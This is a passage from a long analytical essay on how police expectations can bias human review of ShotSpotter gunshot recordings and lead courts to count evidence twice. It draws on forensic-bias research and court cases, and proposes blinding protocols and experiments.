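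Shell casings that police found near the doorway give some support to the Godinez shots, although nobody could match them to the bullets that hit the agent. The fifth shot in Rochester depends more on the analysts' judgment, because the software did not report it and the physical evidence is disputed. It is reasonable to suspect that the request for more shots made the analysts readier to call the noise a gunshot, but there is no record of what they would have called it without that request.

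Researchers may still be able to find out. The extract played to the jury contains the early noise, so they could cut it out and place it among clips of other street sounds, including known gunshots and firecrackers. They could then play the clips to trained analysts who had never heard of Simmons. If these analysts called the noise gunfire about as often as they did the known gunshots, the case for a fifth shot would be much stronger. If most of them called it something else, the police request would be a likely reason why the original analysts called it gunfire.

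## When a report repeats the investigators' belief as independent evidence

Suppose a detective has an eyewitness who saw a suspect fire a gun, and asks SoundThinking for a forensic report. The analyst hears about the eyewitness, listens to an ambiguous recording and calls the sound a gunshot. At trial, the prosecutor points out that the eyewitness and the acoustic expert agree. But if the analyst would have called the sound a firework without the detective's account, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert was partly repeating the eyewitness.

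This is laundering, which means presenting a judgment as independent of the investigators' belief when that belief helped to shape it. The word suggests a deliberate scheme, as it does with money, but everyone involved can be honest. To show that it happened in a particular case, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The analyst learned what the police believed.
2. This knowledge changed the analyst's judgment.
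3. Someone presented the result to the court as independent of the police belief.
4. The court therefore counted the same information twice.

A critic who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only about 41% sure of all four.

### What the analyst heard

In real-time review, as in the Chicago murder case, the argument usually fails because police have no theory yet. It is more plausible in forensic review. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes notes that DNA analysts wrote while they worked. One analyst in California wrote that the prosecutor "wants to connect this guy to scene w/DNA". The notes are good evidence that an analyst can know which result the prosecution wants. But Thompson collected them because they intrigued him, so we can't tell from them how common such knowledge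 is, and none of them concerns gunshots.

ShotSpotter's defenders could fairly reply that analysts have to learn some of what police believe to search for a missed shot. Knowing too little is also dangerous. Thompson cites the forensic scientists Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, who described laboratories that ran useless or even harmful tests because the analysts had misunderstood the case. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) reports that the Sydney Declaration, a more recent statement of principles for forensic science, objected to specialists working in isolation from one another.

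A critic needs to show what the police told the analyst, not only that they spoke. An analyst who is told only a time window learns much less than one who is told that the suspect fired first. The Rochester analysts were somewhere in between, since police seem to have asked them to look for more shots without telling them how many.

### A doubtful bang and an eyewitness

It is harder to establish that the police account changed the analyst's judgment. An invented example can show what would follow if it did.

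Suppose again that an analyst scores sounds by how much they resemble gunfire, and that the scores for gunshots and for other bangs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This time, gunshots average only 1.5 and other bangs 0. A neutral analyst who sets the threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.75, recognises 77% of the gunshots and mislabels 23% of the other bangs as gunfire. The analyst is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to report gunfire if the sound was a gunshot as if it was another bang.

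Then a detective tells the analyst about the eyewitness, and the analyst's threshold drops by 0.75, to zero. The analyst now recognises 93% of the gunshots but mislabels 50% of the other bangs as gunfire, so the likelihood ratio of a gunfire report falls to about 1.9.

The court will hear from the eyewitness too. Suppose that this testimony, by itself, makes the odds of a gunshot four to one. Among 1,000 such cases there would be 800 gunshots and 200 other bangs:

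| | Analyst who has not heard about the eyewitness | Analyst who has |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshots called gunfire | 619 of 800 | 747 of 800 |
| Other bangs called gunfire | 45 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 77% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio of a gunfire report | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Odds of a gunshot after a gunfire report | 13.7 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |

The analyst who knows about the eyewitness is right more often, but their report of gunfire is weaker evidence. A court that doesn't know about the detective's call will multiply four by 3.4 and get odds of about 13.7 to one that someone fired, when the evidence supports only 7.5 to one. It will put the chance that nobody fired at 7% instead of 12%.

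The analyst in the example isn't gullible for calling the sound gunfire. A score of zero is about three times as probable for a sound that came from something other than a gun as it is for a gunshot. Giving the eyewitness's statement a weight of three is therefore enough to justify the call, and the statement deserves a weight of four.

But all the extra accuracy comes from the eyewitness. With the lower threshold, the analyst reports gunfire for 183 more sounds, which score between 0 and 0.75. Of these, 128 (70%) are gunshots. Yet each recording, considered alone, is evidence against a gunshot. The analyst calls them gunfire because of the eyewitness, and the court then treats them as acoustic support for the eyewitness.

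An analyst accused of bias could answer that the recording would have led to the same conclusion anyway. This would often be true. In the example, 664 of the 847 gunfire reports (78%) would have been the same without the detective's call. But this doesn't restore the value of the reports, because the court can't tell which of them are among the other 183. The defence is much stronger if the recording is unmistakable, since its score would be far above either threshold.

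All these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether a detective's account changes a gunshot analyst's threshold, or by how much.

### The criminalist's paradox

Curley and colleagues say that task-irrelevant context may make forensic decisions more accurate, and in the example it does. If the only aim were to label as many sounds correctly as possible, the analyst should listen to the detective.

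However, accuracy is a poor measure of what a report adds to the other evidence. At odds of four to one, someone who wrote "gunfire" on every form without opening the audio would be right 80% of the time, which is better than the neutral analyst. Those reports would be worthless as evidence because they would be just as probable without a gunshot as with one. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes a reply to Curley and colleagues in which the psychologist Jeff Kukucka made a similar point. He argued that someone with no fingerprint training could achieve respectable accuracy by copying the DNA results, but that calling that person a fingerprint expert would be absurd.

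Thompson calls this problem the criminalist's paradox. Analysts who use context to improve their own accuracy can make the court more likely to reach the wrong answer. His example is an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so the examiner has probably improved the chance of being right. But suppose the examiner would wrongly report a match once in 10,000 comparisons without hearing of a confession, and twice in 10,000 after hearing of one. If nothing else changes, hearing of the confession halves the match's value as evidence.

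Some forensic scientists defend using context by noting that doctors consider a patient's whole history and don't diagnose from one test. Thompson answers that the doctor makes the final decision, as a judge or jury does, whereas the forensic scientist is more like the technician who interprets a scan. He cites a study in which knowing about a patient's symptoms and other tests greatly increased false positives among experts reading heart ultrasounds. So context helps the person who has to weigh all the evidence, but not the analyst who writes a report for trial.

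A less familiar side of the paradox is that a report contradicting the police is worth more when the analyst knew what they believed. If an analyst who has heard about the eyewitness still says that the sound wasn't gunfire, that answer is 7.5 times as probable when there was no gunshot as when there was one. For the neutral analyst, the ratio is only 3.4. But prosecutors are unlikely to build a case on such a report, so the reports that do most to convict people are the ones that lose value from exposure.

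Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, used data from a large test of fingerprint examiners to calculate how much a shifting threshold could matter. At the threshold those examiners seemed to use, an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cut this to around 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut it to 39. The ratio falls this sharply because the examiners rarely made false identifications, so a few more would increase the false identification rate by a large proportion.

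He then added a simple legal system. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure, the court convicts half the time. With thresholds close to those in the fingerprint test, the court convicts 62.4% of guilty suspects and 1.6% of innocent ones. If the examiner's thresholds for identifying and for excluding a suspect both drop by one standard deviation, the court convicts 74.4% of guilty suspects and 6.3% of innocent ones.

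In the model, the examiner uses the lower thresholds for everyone. Because this court never convicts without an eyewitness, the conviction rates would be the same for a biased examiner who lowered the thresholds only after hearing that an eyewitness had picked the suspect out.

Thompson also found conditions in which lower thresholds are better overall. He gave each correct verdict one point and subtracted one for each guilty person acquitted and ten for each innocent person convicted. The same drop in thresholds raises the score from 31 to 47 if nine in ten suspects are guilty, but lowers it from 77 to 33 if only one in ten is. Defenders of context therefore have a real argument, provided that police nearly always have the right person and we are willing to convict more innocent people in order to convict more guilty ones.

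He gives three reasons why examiners shouldn't act on it. They hear about the case mainly from police and prosecutors, so they can't judge well how strong it is. Judging the whole case isn't their job. And the method puts innocent suspects at greater risk, which legal tradition mostly forbids. The first reason seems the strongest for gunshots, because an analyst may hear that a witness saw the shooting but not that the witness was two streets away.

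The philosophers Sikorski and Gebharter treat the paradox as a counterexample to the principle of total evidence, which is that people should use all the relevant evidence they have. They conclude that a judge should follow the principle, but a forensic examiner carrying out a defined procedure should use only the evidence the procedure calls for. It may be possible to keep the principle by applying it only to beliefs. An analyst could privately conclude from all the evidence that there was a gunshot, but report only what the recording adds. However, an analyst who already believes there was a gunshot may not be able to tell how they would have judged the recording without that belief.

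They acknowledge that nobody has tested how irrelevant context affects real verdicts, and that such a study may be impossible, partly because researchers would have to know which verdicts were correct. A 2022 simulation supports the theory, but like Thompson's model, it depends on its creators' assumptions.

### Evidence that props itself up

Witnesses can also pass information to one another before any of them testifies. *Contextual bias and cross-contamination in the forensic sciences* (Edmond, Tangen and colleagues, 2015) describes how analysts hear about a case, form opinions that the information may have influenced, and then reveal those opinions to other experts and ordinary witnesses. Lawyers later present the results as separate lines of evidence that confirm one another. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bite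 mark examiner who knows the DNA result. The court gets the DNA evidence once from the DNA analyst and again, without realising it, from the bite mark examiner.

This seems to have happened to Josiah Sutton, a young Texan whose case Thompson recounts. A rape victim identified Sutton, and a DNA analyst who knew about the identification before running the test reported that he could not be excluded as a source of a mixed sample. The victim then learned of the DNA result before testifying, which seems to have made a shaky identification firmer. The identification and the DNA evidence were both wrong, and later DNA testing exonerated Sutton.

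A gunshot case can be circular in a further way, because the police belief may have started with ShotSpotter. For example, an alert might send officers to a street, where they ask a resident about gunfire. The resident had heard a bang and thought little of it, but now feels fairly sure it was a shot. A detective tells this to a forensic analyst, who listens to the same recording and calls it gunfire. The court then hears about an alert, a witness and an expert report, all of which depend partly on one reviewer's decision in the first minute.

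Strictly, double counting occurs only if the court also hears the police information directly. If the court doesn't, a report influenced by that information can be better evidence than one that isn't. Suppose a detective judges correctly whether there was a gunshot 80% of the time. The analyst lowers the threshold for reporting gunfire by 0.75 when the detective says there was a gunshot, and raises it by 0.75 when the detective says there wasn't. A gunfire report then has a likelihood ratio of 5.5, compared with 3.4 if the analyst never speaks to the detective. A court that would otherwise learn nothing of what the detective knows should prefer the report from the analyst who spoke to the detective.

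If the court also hears the detective's evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of four, it can overstate the odds. Starting from even odds and multiplying four by 5.5 gives 22 to one, but the correct odds are still 7.5 to one. A test of analysts' accuracy in ordinary casework could make this error worse, because it would produce the figure of 5.5 and make it look scientific.

Even when a court counts the information only once, it may not know who it came from. The trial judge thought the Rochester jury disbelieved most of the officer's account. If the police request for more shots reflected that account, and made the analysts more inclined to hear another shot, the jury may have accepted from an expert part of a story it hadn't believed from the officer.

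### A report without an author

A court can treat a report as independent evidence even though most people in court would not claim outright that the analyst knew nothing of the police theory. SoundThinking's advice to check its reports against other evidence assumes that the reports are independent. A court can also think a report is independent because it doesn't realise that a person was involved.

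In December 2018, two women in Pittsburgh told police that Angelo Weeden had blocked their car with his own and tried to open a door. They said they heard four gunshots as they drove away, and two bullets had hit the car. Officers found no physical evidence of gunfire in the street. At trial, prosecutors introduced the company's Investigative Lead Summary, a quick report provided without a forensic analyst's review. It listed two shots. The city detective who explained the report had not helped prepare it and didn't know whether anyone at the company had reviewed the data. Two people testified that Weeden had been with them. The jury convicted him, and he received a sentence of 10 to 20 years.

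Weeden argued that the Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution, which entitles defendants to face the witnesses against them, gave him a right to question whoever was behind the summary. The trial court said he could not cross-examine a witness who "simply does not exist" or whom he had not identified. In 2021 Pennsylvania's Superior Court, an appeal court, agreed. It described the summary as "automatically generated by a computer system" and said that no person had altered it.

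The state's supreme court upheld the conviction in November 2023, but for a different reason. Chief Justice Todd (2023), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, explained that the right to confront a witness covers only "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those that people make mainly to prove past events for a prosecution. A laboratory certificate that a powder is cocaine is testimonial, but a 911 call for help usually isn't. Todd treated the summary like the 911 call because the system had collected the data within seconds so that police could respond to an emergency, even though the company had produced the document more than six months later. She expressly left open whether the summary was the work of a machine alone.

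Justice Wecht (2023), in a concurring opinion, said that the lower courts had plainly misread the document. The detective had testified that a human reviewer checks everything reported to police as gunfire, and the summary contained an email address for the reviewer who published the incident. Wecht concluded that this reviewer was the witness the trial court had said did not exist. He joined the ruling only because US Supreme Court precedents required it, and complained that they oblige his court "to look the other way." Justice Brobson (2023) joined the majority in full but wrote that he was not "entirely at ease".

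Wecht may have overstated how much the reviewer changed. He noted that the summary had three audio files but listed only two shots, and inferred that the reviewer had rejected one of three sounds. The files could also be recordings of the same two shots from three sensors. A witness from the company could have settled this in a minute. (The same witness might have explained the time of the shooting, which is 7:43 p.m. in Todd's opinion and 2:43 p.m. in Wecht's. The gap is exactly the difference between Pittsburgh's winter time and the universal time that computers often use.)

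The reviewer in Weeden's case doesn't appear to have repeated the investigators' belief. The women reached the police station about two minutes after officers responded to the alert, so the reviewer can't have known their story. The reviewer also can't have been copying them, because the women heard four shots and the summary listed two. Based on the court opinions, the review was about as independent as a human judgment of a gunshot can be.

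But the mistake about authorship would matter a great deal if the reviewer or analyst had heard from the police, because nobody will ask what the author knew if the court believes the document has no author. The detective in Weeden's trial also said that the company's operators may update a summary with information from the officers who respond. There is no sign that they did so here, but if they had, the jury could have received police information in a document that an appeal court considered the product of a computer. Todd's comparison with a 911 call would be much less convincing for such additions, since she relied on the data having come in before anyone was a suspect.

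Defendants probably have a stronger right to question the expert who wrote a Detailed Forensic Report. The expert prepares it for court after the event, so it is much more like the cocaine certificate than the 911 call. An Illinois appeal court decided in 2022 that a trial court had been wrong to admit even a ShotSpotter summary, although prosecutors in that case had conceded that it was testimonial. The right to cross-examine therefore seems strongest for forensic review, where contextual bias is also most likely.

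Hall (2026), in *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*, reports that, according to the same court, alerts combined with other factors can also form the basis for an arrest. Using alerts this way is easier to defend because an arrest requires less certainty than a conviction, but it still matters whether the other factors are independent of the alert. If an officer finds a man's behaviour suspicious mainly because ShotSpotter has just reported gunfire nearby, the alert and the suspicion shouldn't count as two separate reasons.

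### Whether jurors make the correction themselves

Jurors don't multiply likelihood ratios, and they might avoid double counting by giving less weight to an expert who had heard the police theory. Kukucka, Hiley and Kassin (2020), in *Forensic Confirmation Bias*, tested this in three experiments with 765 members of the public, who read a trial summary. For some, the summary included testimony from a forensic examiner. The examiner either knew or didn't know that the defendant had confessed, and either admitted or denied that the confession could have affected his opinion.

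When the examiner admitted that knowing about the confession could have influenced him, people generally discounted his testimony, which affected their verdicts. When he denied it, they tended to believe him and gave his opinion as much weight as that of an examiner who had never heard about the confession. In the gunshot example, giving the two analysts equal weight would mean using the ratio of 3.4 for both.

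This is the best evidence that courts count the same information twice, although reading a summary differs from sitting through a trial and deliberating with other jurors. It is also bad for defendants, because most examiners in the 2017 survey did not think bias affected their own judgments, so they would probably deny it in court. Jurors would then be trusting a sincere denial from an examiner who can't tell whether bias played a part.

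Jurors seem unlikely to be more sceptical of an acoustic expert than of a fingerprint or DNA expert. In *"Not Scientific" to Whom?*, Kukucka and Famulegun (2024) asked 431 people to judge a mother accused of killing her daughter. A medical examiner testified either that the child had died from abuse or that she had fallen down the stairs. The two versions differed by only about 3% of their words. Prominent medical examiners have said that such decisions by examiners are "not scientific", but people rated both versions as highly scientific, and the examiner's opinion strongly affected their verdicts. A gunshot report with coordinates and times to a thousandth of a second would presumably look at least as scientific.

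Even sceptics of contextual bias research accept this part of the argument. The Open University's *CSI*, an article about Curley and colleagues' review, warns that jurors may treat a confession and a forensic result as independent evidence even when the confession helped the examiner interpret the forensic evidence.

### Questions, records and shell casings

Cross-examination is the traditional answer to this problem, and Kukucka and colleagues' results suggest that it can work if the expert admits that the police account may have influenced them. But people are bad at noticing what influences them. Thompson describes shoppers who compared four pairs of socks and strongly preferred whichever pair was furthest to the right. When researchers asked whether the position had influenced them, they denied it and praised the socks. An honest gunshot analyst might similarly deny that the police account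 had any influence and cite a faint pulse in the recording.

A defence lawyer would therefore do better to ask what police told the analyst, and when, than whether it made any difference. The lawyer could ask whether the analyst, before counting the shots, knew how many casings officers had found, whether there was an earlier count, and who asked for another. An analyst may remember the answers, and emails can confirm them. But the lawyer needs such records before the trial, and in Rochester the defence lacked some of them.

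Disclosure would help with that. Edmond and colleagues say analysts don't usually record in their reports the irrelevant information they were exposed to. A gunshot report could easily list every message from the police, along with its date and what the analyst had found by then. Thompson thinks examiners who adjust their thresholds to the strength of a case should at least say so.

But a court that learned about the detective's call in the example still wouldn't know to replace 3.4 with 1.9. It could easily correct too little, but it could also correct too much by ignoring a report that still has some value. To choose the right number, it would need test results for analysts who had heard that kind of police account, and there don't seem to be any for gunshots. Having the analyst report a likelihood ratio instead of a label wouldn't help much either. This would remove the threshold, but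 Thompson warns that the police account could inflate the ratio itself.

Independent physical evidence is the best of the three answers when it exists. If a video in the example multiplies the odds of a gunshot by 100, they become about 750 to one with the correct value for the report and about 1,370 to one with the inflated value. A court that uses the inflated value still counts the eyewitness twice, but the chance that nobody fired is about 0.1% either way, so the mistake hardly matters.

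But the physical evidence has to bear on the point in dispute. The bullet holes in the women's car are good evidence that someone shot at them, but neither the holes nor the ShotSpotter summary can show that it was Weeden. Likewise, better proof of a gunshot would not have helped decide who shot Safarain Herring in Chicago, and evidence of the officer's four shots in Rochester could not support the claim of a fifth shot.

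Physical evidence also can't confirm a shot count it helped produce. If the analyst settled on nine shots after hearing about nine casings, a prosecutor who tells the jury that the two numbers match is using the casings as evidence twice.

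## How gunshot review could be shielded from police expectations

Other strong evidence can make up for a biased gunshot report, but a court often has none on the point in dispute. It would be safer to withhold the police account from the analyst until the analyst has written down an answer. Forensic laboratories have tried several ways of doing this, mostly with fingerprints, bullets and documents.

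### Recording an answer before hearing the story

In sequential unmasking, which researchers proposed for DNA work in 2008, examiners interpret the crime scene sample before they see the suspect's. They can then change their interpretation as often as they like, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient, because bias can still cause a documented change. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in their first answer, and the laboratory limits what they can change later.

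They suggest several possible limits on how examiners revise their first analysis. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the analysis but not delete from it. Or it could let them revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but require a blind review by someone else before they change a confident one.

The add-only rule would be a bad choice for gunshots. The disputed change in Rochester was a fifth shot that analysts added after police asked for more. The rule would have allowed that change, but it would stop an analyst from withdrawing a shot that turned out to be an echo. A limit based on confidence seems better. An analyst who first wrote "two shots, possibly a third" could more easily justify a change to three than one who had been sure of two.

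Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the procedure in 2021 to cover any kind of forensic decision, including those that don't involve comparing evidence with a suspect's sample. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned the expanded version into a worksheet. A case manager or analyst scores each piece of information from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give a suspect's confession 5, 3 and 5. The examiner sees items with high scores late or never.

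When the task is counting shots, the number of casings might score 5 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance but only 1 for subjectivity, since anyone can count casings. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because an objective fact can still bias a count that should be independent. The scores are also the researchers' judgments, and the worksheet gives no cutoff for a score that is too high.

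An experiment on criminal risk assessment gives some reason to doubt that the order of information matters. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) describe asking 308 members of the public to assess a fictitious offender with a standard tool for predicting reoffending. Irrelevant details biased the participants' final judgments equally whether people saw them before or after using the tool.

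Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded procedure would leave out irrelevant details altogether, not just delay them. They also criticised the researchers for telling participants the correct score from the tool, which real assessors don't get. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that assessors in their field often have to decide for themselves what is relevant, and that giving everyone the correct score gave them the same starting point.

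If anything, the second criticism makes the result more worrying for gunshot review. Irrelevant details swayed these participants even though they had the correct score. An analyst who has only a doubtful first impression may do no better. The procedure can protect the answer an analyst writes down before hearing the police account, but not one they give afterwards, so a court should see both.

### Case managers and second analysts

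Someone other than the analyst has to hold the case information while the analyst works. The National Institute of Justice describes a "case manager model", in which managers know everything about a case and give examiners only the information they need. At a gunshot detection company, the case manager would take the detective's calls and emails, and the analyst would never speak to the detective.

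A laboratory that can't shield its first examiner can still have a second one repeat the key judgments blind. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners who knew it disagreed in 4% of cases, those who didn't would disagree in about 17%. The study used real cases without known answers, so the extra disagreements may not all have exposed mistakes, but a second examiner who almost always agrees with the first can't be catching many.

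At the Houston Forensic Science Center, pairs of firearms examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind verifications (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). All eight pairs agreed after discussion. Some discussions may have corrected a mistake, while in others one examiner may have given way. A gunshot report should therefore include both analysts' original answers, even if they later agree.

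Blind checking doesn't have to be expensive. *Contextual information management* describes a New Zealand trial in which a second examiner interpreted bloodstains without the case information or the first examiner's notes. After ten cases, there was wide agreement that this had little effect on staffing, cost or time, though ten cases is a small sample. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Costa Rica's forensic science department has tried linear sequential unmasking, training and blind tests in its questioned documents section. The department published an account of this work in December 2024 as a basis for using these methods more widely.

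Repeating a gunshot analysis would take longer than checking a bloodstain. If a second analyst had spent another eight hours on each of the 586 reports the company prepared for New York, the extra work would have taken about 4,700 hours, or roughly two and a half years for one person working full time. That is considerable, but not excessive for evidence in nearly 600 cases.

### Test cases that look like real ones

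Since 2015, the Houston laboratory has also hidden mock cases among its examiners' normal work. Its quality staff invent a name, an address and an offence, then submit the evidence as if it came from a real police officer, who has agreed to this. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 of these items, including the blind verifications. Examiners had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on the form was too neat or a bullet looked too clean. An examiner who spots a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who wrongly suspects a real case pays a dollar.

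All 901 results were satisfactory by the laboratory's standards, but some of those standards were easy to meet. An examiner who found no fingerprints on an object still passed by using the right techniques in the right order. Only four of the completed items were audio or video, and they tested skills like enhancing or converting a recording, not identifying a sound.

Examiners may behave differently when they know they are taking a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of the Houston data, co-written by Scurich, in which firearms examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a test. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised any tests, other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal is investigating concerns about the paper. If the finding is right, gunshot analysts might be more cautious about ambiguous sounds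 in an announced test than in a real case.

Supplies for Houston's audio and video tests cost $221 in 2018, compared with $4,125 for tests from outside suppliers. Staff time costs more, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time people to run such a programme across all its sections.

Real-time gunshot review would suit blind testing very well because the reviewers hear so many sounds. They received about 2,070 a day from Chicago alone in 2021, so one test in every thousand sounds would have produced about 750 tests a year. The software would need to block any alert from a test before it reached the police.

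Forensic reviews are much rarer. Even if analysts made no mistakes in 60 tests, their true error rate could still be about 5%. At one test a month, which was Houston's target for audio and video, 60 tests would take five years.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with a gunshot wound, and ShotSpotter has sent no alert. A detective emails the company to ask whether it can find the shots. The email says that a witness heard three shots at 9.12 p.m. from a blue car outside 40 Elm Street, and that officers found three casings there.

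The email goes to a case manager, who saves that evening's audio before the nearby sensors overwrite it. The manager extracts the ten minutes from 9.07 to 9.17. Software then picks nine other ten-minute stretches at random from the same sensors and evening, shuffles all ten and removes the clock times. The analyst receives the ten recordings, the sensor positions and the air temperatures, but not the email or the algorithm's labels.

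A wider window lets in more unrelated noises. That would be a disadvantage if the analyst had only one recording, but the other nine show how easily the analyst mistakes such noises for gunshots. In a neighbourhood with six sharp noises an hour, about 63% of ten-minute stretches contain at least one, so the analyst can't assume that any particular bang is the one police want.

If the analyst reports gunfire in only one of the ten recordings, and it is the one from 9.07 to 9.17, the chance of picking it by luck was one in ten. If the analyst reports gunfire in five, either there was a lot of gunfire that evening or the analyst is hearing it too readily. The case manager can't be sure which, because nobody knows what made the sounds in the other recordings. Either way, a report of gunfire in the 9.07 to 9.17 recording is then weaker evidence that the company has found the shots that hit this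 man.

For each sharp noise, the analyst records a label, a location, a shot count and a confidence level. The entry for the 9.07 recording might read: "Two gunshots, fairly confident. A third pulse 0.23 seconds later, probably an echo. Origin within 30 metres of the marked point." The analyst also lists which sensors and pulses the calculation used and which it left out, and why. The software then locks the entry.

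A second analyst reviews the same ten recordings without seeing the email or the first analyst's notes, and also counts two shots. Their agreement suggests consistent judgment, but both heard the same recordings, so the same echo could have misled them.

The case manager now gives the first analyst the case information in stages, leaving the casings until last. After learning that officers found three casings, the analyst listens again and decides that the third pulse was a shot after all. The log records when the analyst changed the count, what the analyst had just learned and why the count changed.

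If the analyst's reason is that the third pulse follows the second by the same interval at four sensors, anyone with the recordings can check it by measuring the intervals. If the only reason is that the pulse sounds more like a shot on a second listen, a third analyst who knows nothing about the case should judge the pulse.

The court can then see from the report that both analysts counted two shots before hearing about the case, and that one changed the count to three after learning about the casings. A prosecutor could fairly use the first count to support the witness's claim that someone fired, but could not fairly present the third shot as an independent match with the casings.

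### Where the protocol would be hard to use

Real-time reviewers have less than a minute, so they can't wait for a case manager or go through ten recordings. But they rarely have a police theory to be shielded from, and choosing a label before seeing the software's would add almost no time. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for fingerprint searches, in which a colleague shuffles the computer's list of candidates and the examiner sees the rankings only after making a first decision. If a gunshot reviewer and the software disagreed, the alert could still go out at once, with a note about the disagreement.

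Urgency is less of a problem in forensic review, which usually takes two to three weeks. But a report on a shooting by an officer can be due within 24 hours. That would be tight for two analysts working eight hours each, though they could work at the same time.

The objection that police must say where to look applies only to forensic searches for missed shots. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, finds it unclear how the expanded procedure could work for crime scene investigators. The procedure would be easier for a gunshot company to use, because a case manager can divide a recording into parts before the analyst hears it, and nobody can do the same with a crime scene before investigators see it.

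The extra recordings create a privacy problem because analysts would hear nine stretches of street audio that nobody had asked about. If they heard only a second or two around each sharp noise, they would overhear less, but they might miss faint shots that the software hadn't picked out.

A shortage of staff could affect both kinds of review. It should be less of a problem for SoundThinking than for a small crime laboratory, because the more than 170 municipalities the company serves could share its case managers. The managers' independence may be harder to arrange. A case manager who answers to the sales department has a reason to keep detectives happy. Houston's quality staff are separate from the laboratory sections and report directly to senior management.

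Analysts may also lose useful context. In forensic review they get most of it later, and the court can still hear the witness. Withholding case details made no difference in the experiment by Pena and colleagues. Real-time reviewers could still be given details such as the date and the neighbourhood.

Forensic analysts can still revise their answers in a biased way under the protocol. It only preserves the earlier answer, so a court that ignored that answer would gain very little. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures to reduce bias. Experts may deserve the extra weight if the procedures work, but a company could also fill in the worksheets while its analysts kept taking calls from detectives.

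### A test with known sounds

Nobody knows how much of this protection gunshot reviewers need. To find out, researchers could fire guns, set off firecrackers, use nail guns and make other bangs on streets that already have sensors, noting the source, position and number of the bangs. Reviewers would then judge the recordings with no police account, a correct one or a misleading one, assigned at random. They would see the algorithm's label for half of the judgments in each group, and the algorithm would also classify every recording by itself.

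If 30 reviewers each judged 60 recordings, they would make 1,800 judgments, or 300 in each of the six conditions. That is slightly more than the 250 needed to detect a rise in changed judgments from 8% to 17%. More would be better, because judgments by the same person aren't fully independent. Each reviewer would hear a recording only once, and different reviewers would hear it under different conditions.

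Scurich and Albright say a fair test of examiners should include items of varying difficulty, give everyone comparable items, and count every answer, including "inconclusive". They discuss a 2023 bullet test in which about 19% of the answers on the harder comparisons were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match, and the bullets in some test kits were better marked than those in others. Sound files can be copied exactly, so every gunshot reviewer could get the same items.

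Some recordings should contain no gunfire, so that any shot a reviewer reports must be a mistake. Stewart and Kukucka did the equivalent with faces, using only pictures of people who were not the robber, and 57% of the participants who read the random background stories still picked one of them.

The test recordings should reach reviewers through their usual software, as ordinary work. Reviewers could agree in advance to an unannounced test, as Dror's fingerprint experts did, but nobody should mix misleading accounts into real cases. Curley and colleagues recommend that forensic scientists and psychologists design such experiments together, which would make it harder for either group to dismiss the results.

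Researchers should measure separately how well reviewers distinguish the sounds and how readily they say "gunfire". Let H be the share of gunshots that they call gunfire, and F the share of other bangs that they call gunfire. If z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means reviewers are better at telling the sounds apart, and a lower c means they need less evidence to say "gunfire". In the earlier invented example, the detective's account of an eyewitness raised H from 77% to 93% and F from 23% to 50%. d′ stayed at about 1.5 but c fell from 0 to about −0.75, so the analyst became more willing to say "gunfire" without getting better at recognising it. If F had stayed at 23%, d′ would have risen to 2.2, and the account would have helped the analyst hear the difference. To calculate these changes, researchers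 have to tell reviewers that police suspect gunfire for some sounds that are gunshots and some that aren't.

The main possible results would have different consequences:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reviewers without a police account are more accurate than the algorithm | Human review corrects the algorithm |
| The algorithm is more accurate alone than with a reviewer | Reviewers spoil more labels than they fix |
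| Reviewers who see the algorithm's label repeat its mistakes more often | Automation bias, so reviewers should answer before seeing the label |
| Police accounts pull labels, locations or counts towards what police believe, whether or not they are right | Contextual bias, so forensic analysts should work without the accounts |
| Misleading accounts make reviewers report shots in recordings that contain none | Searches for missed shots need the strictest protection |
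| Police accounts change nothing, even in doubtful recordings | Shielding is probably unnecessary for accounts of that kind |

Giving reviewers police accounts might improve their accuracy overall, even if some accounts are misleading. Suppose reviewers are 77% accurate without an account, 90% with a correct one and 50% with a misleading one. The accounts would then raise accuracy if police were right more than about two-thirds of the time. That would be a reason to give them to real-time reviewers, but not to analysts writing for court.

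### What the company and its customers require

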